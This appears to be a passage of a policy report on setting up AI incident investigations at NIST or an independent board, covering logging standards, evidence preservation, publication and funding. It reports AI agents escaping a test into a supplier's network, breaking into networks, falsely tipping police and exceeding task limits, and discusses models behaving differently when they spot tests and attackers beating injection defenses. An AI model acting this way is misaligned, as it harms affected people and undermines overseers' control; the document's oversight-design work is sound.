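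CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the AI Act. The standard covers a developer's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for keeping its systems up to standard. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité showed that standards on risk management and logging were still in draft. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers named late standards as one reason complying with the AI Act had become harder than expected, and they postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

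### How voluntary text becomes binding

The EU has the most formal method. Once the standards bodies publish a standard, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the AI Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer can comply in some other way, but it has to show for itself that its system meets those requirements. EN 18286 gained this legal status on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

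The presumption also protects companies that follow a weak standard. British builders relied on Class 0 in much the same way, long after BRE's tests had shown it was inadequate. If investigators found that a harmonised logging standard missed important events, they would need to tell the Commission as well as the committee, because developers could keep relying on the old text until the Commission withdrew it.

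These standards are also for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. They would not normally cover a cybersecurity test of an unreleased general-purpose model, the kind of test in which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

In the United States, the pressure to follow a standard is less direct. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, federal agencies to write it into their contracts, and insurers to ask whether a customer follows it. For example, if an agent deleted a hospital's appointment records and the hospital sued, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had ignored NIST's advice on limiting what agents can delete.

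The argument is a plausible prediction, but Wallsten and Oh Lam give no example of a court or insurer treating an AI standard this way. These pressures would also affect some companies more than others. An insurer has no influence over a developer that does not buy its policy, and procurement rules matter little to one that sells nothing to the government. State law could fill part of the gap, as California's SB 53 does for large developers that commit to a standard in their safety frameworks.

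### NIST's work on agents

NIST already has a program that could receive findings about agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which dates from February, has three parts:

- voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry leads;
- open protocols that let agents from different companies work together;
- research on identifying agents and testing their security.

The initiative aims to get people to adopt agents with confidence and to keep the United States ahead in the technology. None of its three parts covers incident investigation, though the work on identity would help investigators. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one project would link each logged action to the agent that took it. For now, the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A company could use it to trace its own agents' actions, but Hugging Face could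 not have used it to find out whose agents were attacking it.

In January, NIST (2026) asked the public how to secure AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 substantive replies, and the most common request was to extend NIST's existing documents rather than build a separate system. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, NIST analysts Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting for agents.

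Anthropic and Microsoft both raised a problem with the definition of an incident. SP 800-61 uses the definition in federal law, whose first half applies only to events that occur "without lawful authority", but an agent may cause harm while using access that its owner gave it. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention a scenario from Docusign, the electronic signature company, in which an agent renews a million-dollar contract without any human checkpoint. Nobody has broken in, and the agent's password is valid. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* makes a similar point about agents that depart from their purpose while using legitimate permissions.

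The second half, on policy violations, might cover the contract, but only if the agent broke a written company policy, and few companies think to write down everything an agent should not do.

The October guidance, which came about seven months after the comments, largely solves this because its definition of a control incident includes implicit limits. SP 800-61 still has the old definition, which NIST cannot simply delete because Congress wrote it. The planned update would be a good opportunity to add the new definition alongside the old one.

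### An example: missing and unread logs

Suppose a team investigates an agent that escaped from a test and got into a medical supplier's network. The developer had kept the agent's transcript, but nobody read it for five months. The developer kept no record of the network traffic, so the team cannot check whether the transcript is complete.

If the team recommended that developers "keep adequate logs and review them regularly", nobody would object, but there would be no way to tell whether a company had complied. Code committees had the same problem with several of NIST's World Trade Center recommendations. A usable requirement needs a test that a company can fail. The figures below are illustrative.

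| Question | Requirement | Test | The developer fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Log every model input and output, tool call and result, outside connection, and change of permissions or model version | An assessor runs a scripted task with 3,000 known events and looks for each in the log | Any event is missing |
| For how long? | 12 months, or until any investigation ends | The assessor requests ten random runs from 11 months ago | It cannot produce all ten within two working days |
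| Is the log complete? | A gateway outside the agent's control keeps its own record of connections | The assessor compares a month of gateway records with the agents' logs | More than one connection in 1,000 has no matching entry |
| Does anyone notice? | Staff learn of actions outside the agent's limits within 24 hours | The assessor stages 59 harmless violations at random times | Staff miss any of them |

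The sample sizes come from probability calculations for repeated trials. If all 3,000 known events appear in the log, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the log loses fewer than about one event in 1,000. If staff catch all 59 staged violations, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of violations like these. If a committee thinks it harsh to fail a company for a single miss, it could allow one, but the assessor would then need to stage 93 violations to reach the same confidence.

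That confidence extends only to violations similar to the staged ones. An assessor in June 2026 might not have thought of staging a false tip to the police. The comparison with the gateway also cannot reveal a missing record of something the agent did entirely inside the test environment.

The 12-month period is harder to justify than the 2026 incidents suggest. The longest delay in discovering one of them was about seven months, well within a year, but developers could discover these incidents only because they still had the records. If a company deleted an incident's logs before anyone noticed the incident, it would not have been counted, so the known delays are probably shorter on average than the true delays.

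The table also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every run would pass the last test. At one minute per transcript, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's filter picked out. An AI model will do most of the reading, as Claude did for Anthropic, and the staged violations would test whether it reads well enough.

### Where the committee would disagree

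SC 42's draft logging standard already covers some of this. The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, has headings for required and recommended information, faults in the logging component itself, storage, and third-party access. The events that trigger logging include software errors, possible attacks, unusual inputs and changes in the model's performance over time. No heading mentions an agent exceeding the limits of its task. A broader trigger might cover that, but an investigator with a case like the medical supplier's would have good grounds to propose listing it separately.

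Large developers would probably accept the list of events more readily than the rules on retention and access. A rule to keep logs for 12 months would end their agreements with some customers not to store their data. A committee could let those customers keep the logs themselves, but an investigator would then need two companies to cooperate. Developers may also object to showing an assessor a model's written reasoning, because it could help a competitor copy the model.

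Smaller companies would object to the cost. ACT, an association of app developers, told NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest companies, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. It was the only respondent to raise the issue directly. The committee could apply the full requirement only to the highly capable agents that the October guidance mainly concerns. That would be a sensible compromise, although it might not cover agents like the one that contacted Philadelphia's police, which was one of Anthropic's smaller models.

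Some committee members would oppose any fixed numbers. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told NIST that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. Without numbers, the standard would again require only "adequate logs". It would be better to answer the objection by checking whether the numbers are reasonable before proposing them.

### What someone has to measure first

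After the Joplin tornado, engineers could not write a rule until they had a wind speed to design for. The logging rule also needs basic figures. Nobody has published how many events typical logging systems lose, what a year of complete logs costs to store, or how many false alarms a monitor raises when it catches 95 percent of staged violations. A laboratory could measure all of these within months by running the same scripted tasks on several companies' systems, which is ordinary work for a measurement agency.

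Other properties are much harder to put into a rule because there is no agreed way to measure them.

**Reliability.** Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, well beyond today's agents. Demonstrating 99.9 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and 99.999 percent takes about 300,000. The committee must also agree on what counts as a failure before testing starts, because an agent that books the right flight on the wrong credit card, for example, could arguably be counted as either a success or a failure.

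An AI agent's measured resistance to hidden instructions depends on how hard the tester tries to get past its defenses. Two respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defenses got past them more than 90 percent of the time. A developer that tests its agent only against a fixed list of malicious web pages can still report a good score, so a standard would have to specify the attacker's skill, time and budget.

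AISI's simulated exercises are a start on measuring how often models exceed their limits, but they covered only cybersecurity. Researchers also can't yet tell whether a model stayed within its limits because it respects them or because it recognized the exercise, so a rule that sets a maximum rate of violations might reward the models that are best at spotting tests.

Incident severity has no agreed scale either, so a rule requiring an independent investigation of every "severe" incident would leave each company to decide which of its own incidents qualified. For now, standards can set more detailed requirements for the evidence a developer keeps than for how its models behave.

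### Would the standard be out of date on arrival?

A common objection is that AI changes too fast for standards. SC 42 took more than two years to produce a final draft on logging, and developers may replace a model several times in that period. The new model can behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's exercises. A standard based on Mythos 5's behavior would have seemed unnecessary by the time Mythos 5.1 came out.

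NIST, too, worries that its documents will go out of date. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often for a single static publication to keep up. They kept the general recommendations in SP 800-61 and moved links to more detailed resources to a website, which NIST can update at any time. NIST also wanted to drop the priority rankings from its Cyber AI Profile, partly because they could make the profile look dated.

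Defenders of standards reply that the parts about evidence and procedure last much longer than the parts about technology. An investigator will want to know what the next model did, when, and who noticed, whatever that model looks like. The table above would need few changes for a model with a completely different design, because the table covers what passes between the agent and the outside world.

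Procedures also become outdated. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 placed the lessons from an incident at the end of a cycle, after recovery. That made sense when recovery usually took a day or two. By 2025 it could take months, and Nelson and colleagues advised organizations to share lessons as soon as they learned them. NIST reissued its definition of an incident in April 2025, and within a year two leading companies were pointing out that it did not fit their agents.

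Even the logging requirement may become less useful. If future models do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read, logs of their written reasoning will lose much of their value, though the network records will remain useful.

A standard that contains only durable procedures has a different weakness, because a company could have an excellent quality management system on paper and still leave the important transcript unread for five months. The standard could instead require a result and leave the technical details to a separate document that NIST can revise every year. For example, an assessor could stage an incident, give the stored logs to engineers who had not seen it, and ask them to reconstruct what happened. The developer would fail if the engineers got the order of events wrong or could not tell which agent was responsible. That test could remain usable for several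 generations of models, and the committee would need to vote again only to change the test itself.

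## What the cases share, and what an AI investigation team at NIST would need

An AI investigation team would need legal powers, staff and money, and somebody would have to act on its findings. The building cases are the best available guide to how this works.

| Case | How investigators got evidence | Time to final report | Cost | Recommendations | First rule change after the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
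| Hyatt Regency, 1981 | Requests through the mayor, and a court's permission to test debris | 7 months | – | – | – |
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Mostly cooperation, with subpoenas in reserve | 4 years for the towers, 7 for Building 7 | $16 million | 31 | One fire rating by 2005, the main changes in 2009 |
| The Station, 2003 | Press, video and purchased materials, while prosecutors held the physical evidence | 2 years 4 months | – | 10 | 5 months |
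| Joplin, 2011 | Study of the damaged area under the 2002 Act | 2 years 10 months | – | 16 | 10 years 6 months |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Orders to testify and hand over documents | 7 years | – | 58 in the final report | Before the final report |
| Champlain Towers South, 2021 | Powers under the 2002 Act, and police who shared the debris | Unfinished after 5 years | At least $22 million set aside | Still to come | About 1 year |

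A dash marks a missing figure. The Surfside figure is the supplemental funding Congress gave NIST for the investigation. It is more than Congress gave to investigate all three World Trade Center buildings, before adjusting for inflation.

The investigators nearly always worked out how the structure had failed, but they had far more trouble learning why somebody had approved it. A handful of famous disasters cannot support a statistical argument, but the same difficulty recurs in them. The Bureau never saw the Hyatt Regency calculations, and NIST found no technical basis for the original insulation in the World Trade Center. ANSI's *NIST Champlain Towers Investigation Brings Building Safety Standards Into Focus* (2025) reports that no records existed from the original construction at Surfside. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) listed record-keeping policies among the possible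 topics for its Surfside recommendations.

Legislators and code bodies also tended to start changing rules before the investigators had finished. Except after Joplin, they acted on the first plausible diagnosis, and the investigators later found some of what it had missed, such as the weak slab design at Surfside. An AI team should expect developers to fix the obvious fault within days and concentrate on what that fix leaves out.

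### Where AI is different

Investigators of a building collapse have to share the wreckage. Florida Trend's *Update on the NIST Champlain Towers South Investigation* describes columns and other pieces of the building in a secure warehouse, where NIST's experts cataloged, measured and modeled them before starting invasive tests. Once an engineer has cut a core out of a column, nobody else can test that piece intact. After an AI incident, a developer can give identical copies of the logs to the police, an accident investigator and a victim's lawyer at the same time.

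The team can record a copy's hash to prove later that nobody has altered the copy. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. But it cannot reveal edits made before the copy, and a company can delete a log as easily as copy it.

After a fire or building collapse, much of the evidence is in public view or held by bystanders. A television crew filmed the Station fire, and photographs helped NIST identify the first failures at Surfside. An AI incident may leave a few entries in the victim's network records, while the developer holds the transcripts and the model and employs the people who made the decisions. An AI inquiry could therefore stop almost completely if one company refused to cooperate.

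A developer may also still be running thousands of identical copies of the failed system the day after an incident. Investigators can test these copies, but a five-year investigation is much harder to defend while systems with the same flaw remain in use.

Secrecy is a bigger problem too. A full report can serve as instructions for repeating the attack if it explains how an agent broke into a network, and may help a competitor if it explains how the developer trained the agent.

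Finally, the industry is very small. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act bill would fall on about five developers. NIST could write to all of them in a day, whereas states and cities decide one by one whether to adopt a new building rule. But the industry's size also makes confidentiality much harder to protect. An engineer who describes a fault in an unreleased model would be easier to identify than an airline pilot who reports a mistake, because the engineer may be one of only a dozen people who could have known about the fault.

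### When the team would act

An AI investigation team would learn very little if it waited for mass deaths, but it would never finish if it investigated every minor lapse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and cites an estimate that near-misses in health care occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar, a team that investigated only after harm occurred would miss nearly all the useful cases.

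In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a more original trigger. Before releasing a powerful model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain grave dangers. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid. If the developer then found that the model had given a non-expert such help, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

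This would make developers think about reportable events in advance. It would also reward them for claiming as little as possible, as Ortega acknowledges, so an official would have to review each case before release. More seriously, the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during tests.

The duty to report should be separate from the decision to investigate. It should be broad and precise, covering control incidents and near-misses above a stated severity. Vague definitions, or ones with loopholes, make it easier to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

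The director should have discretion over which cases to investigate, as under the 2002 Act, and should choose mainly by whether investigators are likely to learn something new. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but a small AI team could not investigate every AI incident. A cautious director might use this discretion to pass over a case that embarrasses a powerful company or the government. Requiring the director to publish reasons for declining any severe case would make this more awkward but would not prevent it.

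### Preserving records and running the model

If the team's powers began only when NIST established it, as under the 2002 Act, the logs might already be gone. A statute could require a developer to preserve the logs, the exact model version and the settings as soon as it discovers a reportable incident. This duty might last 90 days unless the team extended it.

Developers would object to the storage costs, and customers to the loss of privacy. Both objections are weaker if the developer keeps the frozen records itself and hands over only what the team requests. The law would also have to override agreements to delete a customer's data, at least for the tasks involved in the incident.

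The team would then need to run the model. Ortega would give investigators the relevant documents, extensive "black-box" access (giving the model inputs and observing what it does) and some "white-box" access (examining its internal workings). Most replays need only black-box access, as long as the team can choose the instructions, the tools and where the run begins. Ortega expects white-box access to speed up the work but notes that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a particular output.

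Where to run the model is difficult to decide. If the government held copies of several companies' best models, it would become an obvious target for thieves. If the models stay on the developers' computers, the companies under investigation control the equipment. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could run the model on its own machines under the team's instructions, while the team records the traffic with its own equipment and keeps the results.

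That compromise would not cover a model that the developer had shut down as too dangerous, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A statute could let the team order the developer to reactivate such a model in an isolated environment, but only after specialists had approved the isolation. The specialists should sometimes refuse, and the team would then have to rely on the transcripts.

These powers should also cover cloud providers, outside testing companies and customers, just as NIST can follow a building's steel to a scrapyard. Evidence abroad is harder to obtain. In aviation, international rules let investigators from different countries work on the same crash. According to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board spent about $1.6 million on foreign investigations in fiscal 2025, including roughly $300,000 on the crash of a Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, India. AI has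 no comparable arrangement. An agreement between the United States and Britain would be a sensible place to start, since Britain's AISI investigated an American model that misbehaved in a British test.

### Prosecutors, lawsuits and candid witnesses

After the Station nightclub fire, prosecutors had the foam and NIST did not. After an AI incident, prosecutors, NIST and people suing the developer could each have a complete copy of the records, so the law would not need to decide who gets them first.

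Interviews are harder, because the first interviewer can influence what a witness tells the next one. Prosecutors could have the right to ask a judge to delay the team's interviews with named people, perhaps for 60 days at a time, while the rest of the investigation continued. Memories would fade during the delay, which matters when the important question is why an engineer let a test continue, but stopping the whole inquiry would do more harm.

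Witnesses also need a reason to be frank. Keeping the team's report out of damages suits, as the 2002 Act does, would reassure the company's lawyers somewhat, but it would not help an engineer who fears prosecution. A statute could also bar prosecutors from using witnesses' statements to the team against them, much as the Attorney General's undertaking did at the Grenfell Inquiry.

The protection should cover what people say to the investigators, not the documents they hand over. Otherwise a company could shield its most damaging emails by giving them to the team. A plaintiff could still get the original logs and messages through the courts and question the same people under oath. Even so, some victims will feel that the government is protecting the people who hurt them, and in a few cases they may be right. Congress would accept this in return for a better chance of preventing the next incident.

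For less serious events, many people recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim think NASA's lack of power over airlines helped it earn trust, which is encouraging for NIST.

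However, when the Federal Railroad Administration tried the same idea, also with NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that an AI program would do much better, because developers compete fiercely, guard their technical information, and have almost no staff unions to help run it. A voluntary channel would be useful for near-misses, but the team would need legal powers for serious incidents.

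### What to publish, and when

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within about a year, the NTSB completed its investigation and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It also put more than 19,000 pages of evidence in its public docket (NTSB, 2026), so outsiders could check much of its reasoning. They cannot do this with NIST's connection models for World Trade Center Building 7.

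An AI team should withhold working attack methods, personal data and details that would help someone steal a model. But the 2002 Act's test, that disclosure "might" jeopardize public safety, would let a cautious official withhold almost any transcript. A better test would be whether a particular passage would materially help an attacker. The team would have to apply it again after a fixed period, since many weaknesses stop mattering once developers have fixed them. While material is withheld, a few outside experts with security clearances could examine it and rerun the main experiments. The team should not choose these experts alone.

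The law should also set deadlines for interim findings. The ones below are illustrative.

| Time after the team forms | What it publishes | How far it may go |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | The type of system, what it did, and whether similar systems are still running | Facts that the records establish |
| 90 days | Interim findings and urgent recommendations | Causes that replays or several kinds of record support, with the remaining doubts |
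| 12 months | Final report, evidence and proposed text for standards | The full explanation, including staff decisions |

Quick explanations can be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was. A government team that made the same mistake might find it harder to change its mind, particularly if developers had already acted on its advice, so the first notice should not propose a cause. The team could ask for more time for the final report if it published a reason, but the two-week notice should still go out on time.

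A two-week notice could name the affected product without naming the developer's customers. If the model was still dangerous, the team would also need to warn whichever agency could shut it down. Letting the team shut down models would be faster, but every interview would then take place under the threat of a shutdown.

### Making recipients answer

The NTSB has more standing than any other American accident investigator, yet people still decline to follow its recommendations. After the collision near Washington, it recommended requiring aircraft that must already broadcast their positions to also carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and warns the crew. In the NTSB's simulation, this equipment would have first alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The board had recommended such a requirement before the accident, but the FAA had not imposed it.

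Congress did not simply adopt the recommendation either. AVweb's article *NTSB* reports that a bill to require the equipment failed in the House and that some lawmakers worried about the cost. The NTSB opposed a second bill in February 2026 because it omitted the requirement and fell short on other recommendations. *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* (Funk, 2026) reports that the board supported a revised version a month later, although the victims' families wanted tougher deadlines. At the end of July, the NTSB's *News and Events* page carried a statement from the chairwoman about still-open recommendations from the collision.

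The board's overall record is better than this episode suggests, but the figures are hard to interpret. It has issued 15,682 recommendations since 1967, of which 1,143, or about 7 percent, were open in September 2025. Many of the open ones are recent and have not necessarily been refused, and the board can close a recommendation that was never adopted. In fiscal 2025 it issued 138 new recommendations and closed 79 because it found the response acceptable. Anyone can at least see how many are outstanding, whereas for years NIST had no systematic way to measure what its own recommendations had achieved.

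An AI statute could require each developer, agency or standards committee to reply within 90 days, saying either that it accepts the recommendation and when it will act, or why it does not accept it. British ministers replied promptly after fires but said almost nothing, so the team should publish a rating of every reply and check a year later what has changed. Because there are only a few large developers, a public table would fit on one page, and an insurer or a customer could read it in a minute. Standards committees would need more time, since they cannot commit to a change before voting on it.

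Ortega would make the recommendations binding, as regulators in other industries can. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant. An investigator without regulatory power could only have recommended this. But people talk less freely to an agency that can act against them. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on their own work. If Congress wants binding rules for AI, it should give that power to a different agency from the one that investigates.

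### Staff, computing and money

The team would need machine-learning engineers and statisticians to run a replay, people who can trace activity across networks, lawyers who can get a preservation order the same day, and interviewers who know how organizations go wrong. At least one member should have written standards before, so that the team can write its recommendations in a form a committee can use.

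The NTSB's budget is a rough guide to the cost. The President's request for fiscal 2027 includes $145 million for the agency's normal work, excluding a further $42 million to move its headquarters. With 445 full-time staff, that is about $326,000 per person, including offices, laboratories and travel. The marine office has 23 staff and a budget of $6.9 million, but it also draws on a research and engineering office with 48 staff and a budget of $17 million.

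At the NTSB's average cost per employee, 40 people would cost about $13 million a year. The cost of computing is harder to estimate. If a full investigation took ten times the $400,000 worth of computing that METR and Redwood Research used at OpenAI, and the team completed three a year, that would add $12 million, for a total of $25 million. This estimate is crude and may be too low, since the government would be competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. But $25 million is only about a sixth of the NTSB's budget and a tiny fraction of what AI developers spend.

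For NIST, however, $25 million is a lot. It is more than the whole AI center had in 2026, and more than the House bill to put the center into law would authorize each year. NIST had $857 million for research in fiscal 2025, of which it planned to spend $18 million on AI and quantum technology together. For fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) asked Congress to cut the research account by $150 million. An AI team without its own line in the budget would compete for money with everything else NIST does. The construction program already faces that competition, and as a result it declined to investigate the Los Angeles fires.

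An independent agency can lose staff too. The NTSB went from 445 employees in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025 because of retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. But it still keeps an emergency fund of almost $2 million, which it has used for only one accident since 2000. An AI team should have a larger reserve and standing contracts for computing, so that it does not have to start every investigation with procurement.

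### The case for NIST

NIST already knows how to do much of the work. Its engineers have spent decades building copies of things that failed and changing the conditions to see what happens, and replaying an AI incident follows the same logic. CAISI has staff who understand advanced models. Other NIST employees sit on the committees that would turn a finding into a standard. After the Joplin tornado, this committee work kept the investigators' knowledge in use for ten years.

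Congress could also reuse many clauses of the 2002 Act with only modest changes. Starting a new agency would take longer, and developers are releasing new models every few months.

The most immediate objection to subpoena power is that it could damage the center's relationship with developers, whose lawyers might advise them to share less with an agency that could later demand everything. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, yet Wei and Heim describe its investigations as collaborative, partly because participating companies get access to information about the accident. Most railroads stayed out of their industry's system even though it was confidential and voluntary. Developers also have other reasons to let the center test their models, such as hoping for a smoother release.

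The bigger worry is that NIST would have to judge its own work.

 

If a model that CAISSI had tested later broke into a hospital's network, an investigator would have to ask whether the center had missed the warning signs. NIST also helped write the October guidance, so a team might have to report that a developer had followed NIST's advice and failed anyway. BRE had trouble telling its main customer that the official guide was inadequate, and a NIST team may find it even harder to tell its own colleagues that their work fell short.

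Politics is the other difficulty. NIST answers to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and the White House has already removed one director of the AI center. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, State or War (the Pentagon) because Commerce's mission may conflict with safety. The Energy Department has security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but it also answers to the President, so a move there would do little to make the center more independent.

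### How NIST investigated a death in its own laboratory

NIST has already had to investigate itself. On September 26, 2022, an engineering technician died at its National Fire Research Laboratory when part of a raised concrete structure collapsed during demolition. NIST's deputy chief safety officer led the internal investigation. NIST's director then asked a group from the NIST Safety Commission, a panel of seven outside experts, to review the result.

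The reviewers thought NIST's team had established the sequence of events, analyzed the structural failure adequately and correctly identified the immediate cause, which was improper demolition procedures. But they called the investigation incomplete because it stopped too early. They considered the 11 "root causes" NIST listed closer to immediate causes.

For example, one of the 11 was that staff had worked outside the approved scope. The reviewers asked why NIST had let a research team demolish a building structure, and why its safety office had played no meaningful part in the planning. They traced the problem to how the whole agency managed risk. In 2010, an earlier commission had pointed out the lack of safety audits, and NIST had still not fixed it. The reviewers wrote that one of the planned corrections amounted to telling people to "be careful not to let it happen again."

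A separate team of senior managers had examined the wider organization. The reviewers thought the investigators should have done this themselves, partly to avoid a potential conflict of interest with management.

The review was limited because, at the director's instruction, the reviewers relied almost entirely on NIST's report and two briefings. The investigators also came mainly from the safety office and the engineering staff and were not a Construction Safety Team. NIST deserves credit for asking outsiders for their opinion and publishing an unflattering answer. But critics saw a similar weakness in the World Trade Center investigation, where they thought NIST was better at analyzing steel than at questioning people. An AI team with the same habits might report that on-call staff had misjudged an alert without asking why the company had left the decision to them.

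### An independent board or a split

Congress dealt with a similar conflict at the NTSB, which it created in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made independent in 1974. The board can now criticize the FAA, and it told the leaders of two House committees that it could not support their bill. A NIST team would be unlikely to say that about a bill the Commerce Secretary favored. An independent AI board could examine CAISI's tests and NIST's guidance as freely as it examined a developer.

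Defenders of NIST can reply that legal independence does not guarantee much. The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them, but in April 2026 the board listed only four, two of them serving on expired terms. A new AI board would also need its own engineers, computing and reputation, and might spend its first two years acquiring them. These are good arguments against expecting quick results, but weaker ones for leaving the work at NIST permanently, because a statute and fixed terms would still make a board harder to push aside than an office inside a department.

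The alternative is to split the work between NIST and a small independent board. The board would choose the cases, demand the evidence, question the staff and sign the report. NIST would run replays at the board's request, measure anything not yet measured, and take the findings to the standards committees. If CAISI had tested the model, the board would use a different laboratory. This arrangement would probably cost less than a fully equipped board, and NIST could keep its voluntary agreements without having subpoena power.

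When work is split between two bodies, each may leave a task to the other, as BRE and the ministry did with explaining the 2001 cladding test. To prevent this, the board should address each recommendation to a named office, and NIST should have to respond publicly like any other recipient. Some of the investigators should also join the standards committee for a year or two after the report, as Marc Levitan did for much longer after Joplin.

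The split looks like the better design if Congress will fund it. Otherwise, a team inside NIST would still be much better than having developers investigate themselves, as long as someone from outside the agency leads any case involving a model NIST has tested or advice it has given.
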